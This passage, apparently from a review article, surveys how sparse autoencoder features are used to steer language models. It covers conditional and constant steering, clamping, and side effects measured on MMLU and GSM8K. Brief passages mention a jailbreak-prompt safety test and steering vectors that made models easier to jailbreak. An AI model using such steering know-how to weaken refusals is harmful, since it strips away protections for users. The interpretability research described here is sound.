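where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 to 1. It is the information, in bits, that one observation of the feature gives about which set a text came from. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, it is 0.88 − 0.50 − 0.23, or about 0.15 bits. Adding this up over all features gives the divergence between the sets.

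The method, DESSIRT, searches for a vector that would reduce the divergence between the model's current text and a target set. It uses only the encoder to predict how adding a vector v changes a feature's firing probability p. The predicted change is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)(e·v), where e is the feature's encoder direction. DESSIRT then adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one predicted to reduce the divergence most. It uses a similar calculation to estimate how far each candidate would move the model away from a reference set, such as ordinary text, and excludes candidates that exceed a fixed limit. The limit applies to each addition separately, so it doesn't cap the total movement.

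Morise tested this by asking models to write a question about a debate topic and steering them toward one of seven question types, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. A judge classified each question by type and rated its fluency and format from 0 to 5. The reported score is the largest share of questions of the intended type that a method achieved with a rating of at least 4.9 in Gemma-2-9B, or 4.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, so every method had the same limit on damage to fluency and format.

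In Gemma at layer 20, DESSIRT averaged 86.5% correct types and Zhao and colleagues' method averaged 85.8%, practically a tie. At layer 31 they averaged 94.6% and 88.4%, but about three-quarters of that gap came from questions about scope. Prompting averaged 82.0%. In Llama, DESSIRT beat Zhao and colleagues' method on every type except scope, while prompting was far better for questions about causes (85.5% against 44.0%).

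These results provide little evidence about whether the budget reduces side effects. In the main test, the reference set pooled all seven question types and contained no ordinary text. Morise tried budgets of 10 and 30, reported the better result, and found that a smaller budget didn't always preserve fluency. The question test also didn't include a plain mean-difference vector, so it doesn't show how much either SAE method improved on one.

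In a separate test on 100 jailbreak prompts, a simpler version without the budget had the best overall safety score of the steering methods and raised fluency from 4.76 to 4.99. But refusals are usually fluent, and Morise didn't check whether the model also refused more harmless requests, as happened when O'Brien and colleagues steered with a refusal feature.

### The finished vectors are dense

All of these methods produce a single vector that mixes many directions. Targeted steering uses a column of M, which can point well away from the target feature's decoder direction. Zhao and colleagues' method and SAE-RSV adjust a mean difference, and DESSIRT adds up selected features, 100 in the Gemma test. The methods use the dictionary to measure effects or to help choose what to add and remove.

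This keeps some of the dictionary's convenience, because once someone has fitted the effect map for a layer, a user can steer toward any feature by reading off that feature's column, without collecting examples. But fitting the map takes a lot of generated text and has to be repeated for each layer. At the time of Soo and colleagues' work, the only public maps were for layer 12 of the two Gemma models.

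It's also unclear whether an SAE is needed. The main advantage of targeted steering is that it uses the model's output to build the vector, but so does training a dense vector by gradient descent, as in ReFT-r1. Chalnev et al. and Soo et al. showed that measuring effects works better than using a raw feature or a plain mean difference, but neither group tested a dense vector trained this way.

### Can the SAE hide damage?

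Chalnev and colleagues measured effects with one SAE and took their 50,000 directions from another SAE of the same family at the same layer. If both fail to represent some aspect of the model's activations, the fitted map can't predict changes in it. A targeted vector might then appear to have few side effects because the SAE can't detect the ones it has.

SAE features don't capture everything in a model's activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that reconstruction error approaches a constant above zero as SAEs get wider, and that a linear function of the activations can predict a large part of this error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that on clinical text, the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs left more linearly predictable error than SAEs trained for that field. A map fitted with Gemma Scope features could therefore miss some side effects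 on medical answers.

The method has one safeguard that doesn't depend on the SAE. Chalnev and colleagues set each direction's strength by the rise in the model's loss, so a direction that makes the model worse at predicting text gets a smaller measured effect, even if the damage doesn't show up in any feature. This works for broad damage but less well for damage to a narrow ability, such as arithmetic, which might hardly change the average loss.

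The final tests don't rely on the SAE either, since the judge reads the text and MMLU compares answers with a key. If targeted vectors did much more hidden damage than mean-difference vectors, Soo and colleagues should have seen MMLU accuracy fall faster with them at equal strength, but they didn't. This is fairly good evidence against a large hidden loss of knowledge, though it comes from only three topics and 285 questions in one small model.

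The objection applies more strongly to DESSIRT, because it builds vectors using effects predicted from the SAE's own weights, without measuring how the model responds. Morise checked the effects in later layers, but used other SAEs to measure them. The only check that didn't rely on SAEs was a judge that rated the steered text.

These tests could still miss damage to behaviors they don't cover. For example, some of Li and colleagues' mean-difference vectors made models much easier to jailbreak, although most of the vectors had little effect on MMLU. Neither Chalnev and colleagues nor Soo and colleagues tested their vectors for this kind of change.

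## Does it matter when and how a feature is changed?

Side effects can depend more on when and where researchers steer than on which direction they use. In one test, steering a single prompt token with a group of features left a model's MMLU score unchanged, while steering every token with the same features reduced the score to chance. The best practical result for features also comes from an intervention that leaves most of the text unsteered, but researchers can apply a dense vector the same way.

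### Four operations

Constant addition applies the same push to every token:

h ← h + αdᵢ

The second operation fixes a feature's activation at a value c, which researchers call clamping. Replacing zᵢ with c turns the SAE's reconstruction ĥ into ĥ + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ. Adding back the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, gives

h ← h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

The push shrinks as the feature's own activation approaches c, and it points backward if the activation exceeds c. Removing a feature means setting c to 0:

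h ← h − zᵢdᵢ

If the feature is inactive, zᵢ is exactly zero, so the stream doesn't change, but only if the method keeps the reconstruction error. Bhalla and colleagues' edits did not keep it.

A conditional intervention applies a push only if the text passes a test:

h ← h + g(h)·αdᵢ

Here g(h) is 1 if the condition holds, for example if zᵢ is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how far each operation moves the stream along dᵢ for three starting activations, assuming dᵢ has length 1.

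| Operation | Activation 0 | Activation 4 | Activation 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Fix at 10 | +10 | +6 | −2 |
| Remove | 0 | −4 | −12 |
| Subtract 10 if activation exceeds 3 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

On text unrelated to the feature, the first two operations still change the activations at full strength, while the last two have no effect. Removing a dense direction v of length 1 with h ← h − (v·h)v changes nearly every token a little, because v·h is almost never exactly zero. A dense vector needs a separate detector to get the off state that a feature's encoder already has.

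### Keeping regular expressions out of code

The strongest practical case for features involves Benchify, a company that used language models to write fuzz tests, which are programs that run other software on many generated inputs. Benchify wanted these tests to contain no regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text. *Sam Marks's Shortform* reports that the company had already tried and discarded better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. The prompt was long, and changing it to prevent regular expressions made the model misbehave in other ways.

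In December 2024, Karvonen, Pai, Wang and Keigwin published a steering method based on SAE features. The code for their experiment, Tilde Research's *Sieve*, includes constant feature steering, two kinds of conditional feature steering, contrastive activation addition and linear probes. One conditional kind acts only on tokens where the feature fires, and the other steers the whole text once the feature has fired. The researchers generated 200 outputs per method and also ran MMLU. They report that no baseline offered a better trade-off than the SAE methods.

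With 200 outputs, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so small gaps between methods could be due to chance. The team trained its own SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. This took little compute, about nine hours of A100 GPU time according to Tilde Research's *sieve coding* page.

Marks said that, if the result held up, the work was the first known use of SAEs on a problem "found in the wild". He was surprised that feature steering gave finer control than a prompt and had so few side effects. But he thought there was about a 30% chance that the team had been unlucky with its probe data, and guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic examples could train probes that beat the SAEs. He also expected the problem to disappear as larger models got better at following long instructions. Readers of Marks's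 post asked about a simpler baseline that would detect a regular expression in the output, discard that part and regenerate it. Someone replied that this would probably mean regenerating whole blocks of code, not just single lines.

### Does the benefit come from the condition?

Other researchers pointed out that one would expect conditional steering to do less damage than a prompt, because it does nothing when the feature is inactive, while a prompt is present on every input. On this view, the benefit depends mainly on how well the encoder detects regular expressions, and the decoder direction might be no purer than a dense vector.

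This benefit can be large. If constant steering lowers the score on an unrelated test by 10 points, and a condition limits steering to 2% of the questions, the average loss falls to 0.2 points whatever direction the method adds, assuming the damage is similar on every question.

The detector's errors matter more when one detection triggers steering of the whole text. If a feature wrongly fires on one in 1,000 unrelated tokens, per-token steering changes only those tokens, or 0.1%. Per-input steering would change about 39% of unrelated 500-token texts, because that share contains at least one error (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, if the errors are independent).

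An experiment has to vary either the condition or the direction and hold the other fixed to separate their effects. The default methods listed in *Sieve* include two conditional feature interventions and a constant steering vector, but no conditional steering vector. Marks describes the probes as a baseline for both classification and steering, so they may also have been applied conditionally. If so, the features did better in a fairer comparison, but their advantage could still come from better detection, since the probes depended on training examples that were hard to get right.

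In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) come close to varying only the condition for steering. To make GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B less toxic, they subtracted the decoder directions of features for profanity and insults. They compared doing this at every token, throughout any text where a feature had fired, and only at the tokens where it fired. A feature counted as firing when it exceeded a tenth of its maximum activation. The models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and a judge rated the fluency of 250 continuations.

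In GPT-2, constant steering at one layer brought toxicity close to zero, but nearly all the text was incoherent at 1.5 times the feature's maximum activation and above. Both conditional versions largely preserved fluency at every strength but removed less toxicity. The condition mattered much less in Gemma, where fluency stayed about the same under constant steering and conditional steering reduced toxicity nearly as much. However, per-input steering at the highest strength in layer 20 noticeably increased the share of incoherent text.

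The conditional methods also used different features from constant steering. For constant steering, Goyal and colleagues tried features one at a time and reported the best one, while per-token steering used every feature that fired. The GPT-2 result is still good evidence that a condition can prevent damage, because the difference in fluency was so large.

Goyal and colleagues ran ability tests only for feature removal and constant steering. Benchmark accuracy changed little even at the highest strength, and the largest drop was about 6 points on one GPT-2 test. They conclude that the model kept its knowledge. But these benchmarks are a poor measure of side effects, because accuracy hardly changed even when nearly all of the model's written text had become incoherent.

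### Conditions for dense vectors

A dense vector gains from a condition too. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a detector to existing steering methods. If T(h) is the steered version of the stream, they use

h ← (1 − p(h))·h + p(h)·T(h)

where p(h) is a linear probe's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the text shows the unwanted behavior. For a steering vector, T(h) = h + αv, and the formula reduces to

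h ← h + p(h)·αv

This is the conditional operation, except that it uses a dense vector instead of dᵢ and varies the steering strength gradually instead of switching it on or off. If p is 0.02 on a harmless token and 0.9 on a toxic one, the steering is 45 times as strong on the toxic token.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the probe on unwanted texts and a control set that steering should not affect. Because labels for individual tokens are hard to get, they train it on the average activation of each text and then apply it to single tokens. Adding the probe consistently gave a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general performance than applying the same steering everywhere. It worked with contrastive activation addition and two other methods, none of which uses a dictionary, so the advantage of conditional steering isn't specific to SAE features.

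The missing comparison would apply a feature's decoder direction and a dense vector under the same condition. If both did the same damage for the same steering effect, the SAE's success in the regular-expression result would be due to its encoder alone. A user could then use a feature's activation to determine when to steer, and steer with a dense vector.

Such combinations make sense because detecting and steering are separate jobs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports five cases in which a feature passed a causal test for one job and scored zero on the other. It also advises against letting a feature's raw activation trigger an automatic action. In one realistic configuration, 77% of the features that matched a concept by correlation could have triggered actions in response to noise. The paper recommends testing a feature separately for each job, and again whenever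 someone retrains the SAE. A conditional feature intervention needs both tests because it involves both detecting and steering.

### One token or all of them

A method can also limit damage without a detector by steering at a fixed position. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, studied prompts containing a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. To get the model to answer from the passage, they steered only at the last token of the prompt.

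SpARE, the earlier method based on mutual information, can steer with more than 50 features in a single layer. Zhang and colleagues looked for a smaller set. They steered with each candidate feature alone and recorded which features in the same and later layers had the largest rise in activation. They kept 8 to 15 key features, chosen because many other candidates activated them. On two sets of conflicting questions and three models, steering with these features made the models follow the passage in 51% to 79% of cases, compared with 43% to 70% for SpARE.

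They then measured accuracy on MMLU with the same interventions at the last token and at all tokens. These are the results for features chosen on one of the two question sets:

| Model | Unsteered | SpARE, last token | SpARE, all tokens | Key features, last token | Key features, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.1% | 64.1% | 24.2% | 64.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 64.3% | 26.3% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
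| Gemma-2-9B | 69.6% | 68.9% | 23.0% | 69.6% | 60.1% |

Steering all tokens with SpARE lowered the models' scores to the level of guessing and made them produce fragments of web addresses. Steering all tokens with the key features did much less harm but still lowered Gemma's score by 9.4 points. Steering only the last token hardly changed any score, even though the model predicts its answer from that position. The damage from steering all tokens therefore probably came from distorting the question and the worked example before it.

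Last-token steering looks worse on GSM8K. Across both question sets and all three models, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 9.6 points with SpARE and by 1.1 to 5.2 points with the key features. The model has to write out a solution to these problems, and attention lets each new token draw on the altered one, so steering at one token can affect the whole answer.

Zhang and colleagues tuned the strengths for steering one token, so steering all tokens might do less harm at a lower strength. Their baselines were other feature methods, example prompts and a decoding method, so the results show how position and the number of features matter, but not how feature steering compares with dense vectors.

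### Letting the push fade

Steering can also start strong and then weaken. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tried to make base Gemma models reason step by step by steering with one feature. At a constant strength of 600, Gemma-2-2B wrote "Since Since Since", and at 200 it kept some accuracy but still did poorly. Xie therefore reduced the strength with each generated token t:

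αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth, so steering acts mainly on the start of the answer. Reducing the strength this way stopped the repetition, and the steered models solved more problems than the unsteered ones. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP, an easier set of word problems. An answer counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

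| Method | 2B, GSM8K | 2B, SVAMP | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 39.7% | 22.4% | 64.7% |
| Mean difference | 13.0% | 42.2% | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| The word "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 16.4% | 42.3% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| Feature with fading strength | 18.9% | 43.5% | 52.2% | 70.8% |
| The word "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 18.4% | 44.2% | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Eight worked examples | 27.3% | 48.5% | 69.7% | 80.6% |

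The feature beat the mean difference in three of these four comparisons. In the larger model (9B), the mean difference lowered accuracy on SVAMP by 8.7 points, while the feature raised it by 6.1. Appending a word to the prompt produced nearly the same pattern. The mean-difference vector made the 9B model begin its answers with "First", and adding that word by hand lowered SVAMP accuracy about as much. The comparison may therefore show which opening word suits which problems rather than which kind of direction has fewer side effects. Xie also used different values of k for the best 9B results on the two tests, which could slightly inflate the feature's scores.

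Xie kept the strength constant on IFEval, the instruction-following test, and the results were mixed. The mean difference produced valid JSON, a structured data format, in 97.6% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the best feature and 67.1% for appending the word "JSON". It also did slightly better on lowercase text (95.6% against 92.2%), but a feature labeled as rules and conditions in user agreements did better on uppercase text (81.6% against 65.5%). The two methods did about equally well on replies in ten other languages.

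### Suppressing something rare or adding a topic everywhere

The evidence for steering with features is strongest when the goal is to suppress something rare that the dictionary already detects, such as regular expressions or toxic language. The intervention can then stay off for most inputs, and no one has to collect labeled examples to train a detector. When good examples are available, there is also evidence for using a dense vector with a probe. The evidence doesn't show which of the two methods does less damage.

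If a user wants to add a topic such as weddings to every reply, steering only when the wedding feature is active would rarely affect the output, because the feature will be inactive on most prompts. The user has to steer constantly, which can reduce the model's abilities. Prompting and dense vectors trained for steering have a better record on this task, although Jørgensen and Hansen's selected features came close to a fine-tuning baseline.

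It isn't settled whether adding to a feature's activation or fixing it at a set value works better. On text without the feature's topic, the activation zᵢ is 0, so adding 10 and fixing it at 10 have the same effect. Once the model starts to write about the topic, zᵢ rises, and fixing it steers less strongly than adding to it. That should reduce oversteering, but Wu and colleagues got lower scores on AxBench with fixing than with adding. The results for fixing did improve markedly from the 2B to the 9B model. They also tried raising the activation only when it was below the target, which made no significant difference.

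*The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports the opposite result. Fixing the values of Eiffel Tower features made the model mention the tower more than addition did, without harming fluency. Steering with several of these features was only slightly better than steering with one well-chosen feature. Only a narrow range of strengths worked, so it was hard to find one value that suited different prompts. Simply prompting the model to mention the tower still worked better than steering.
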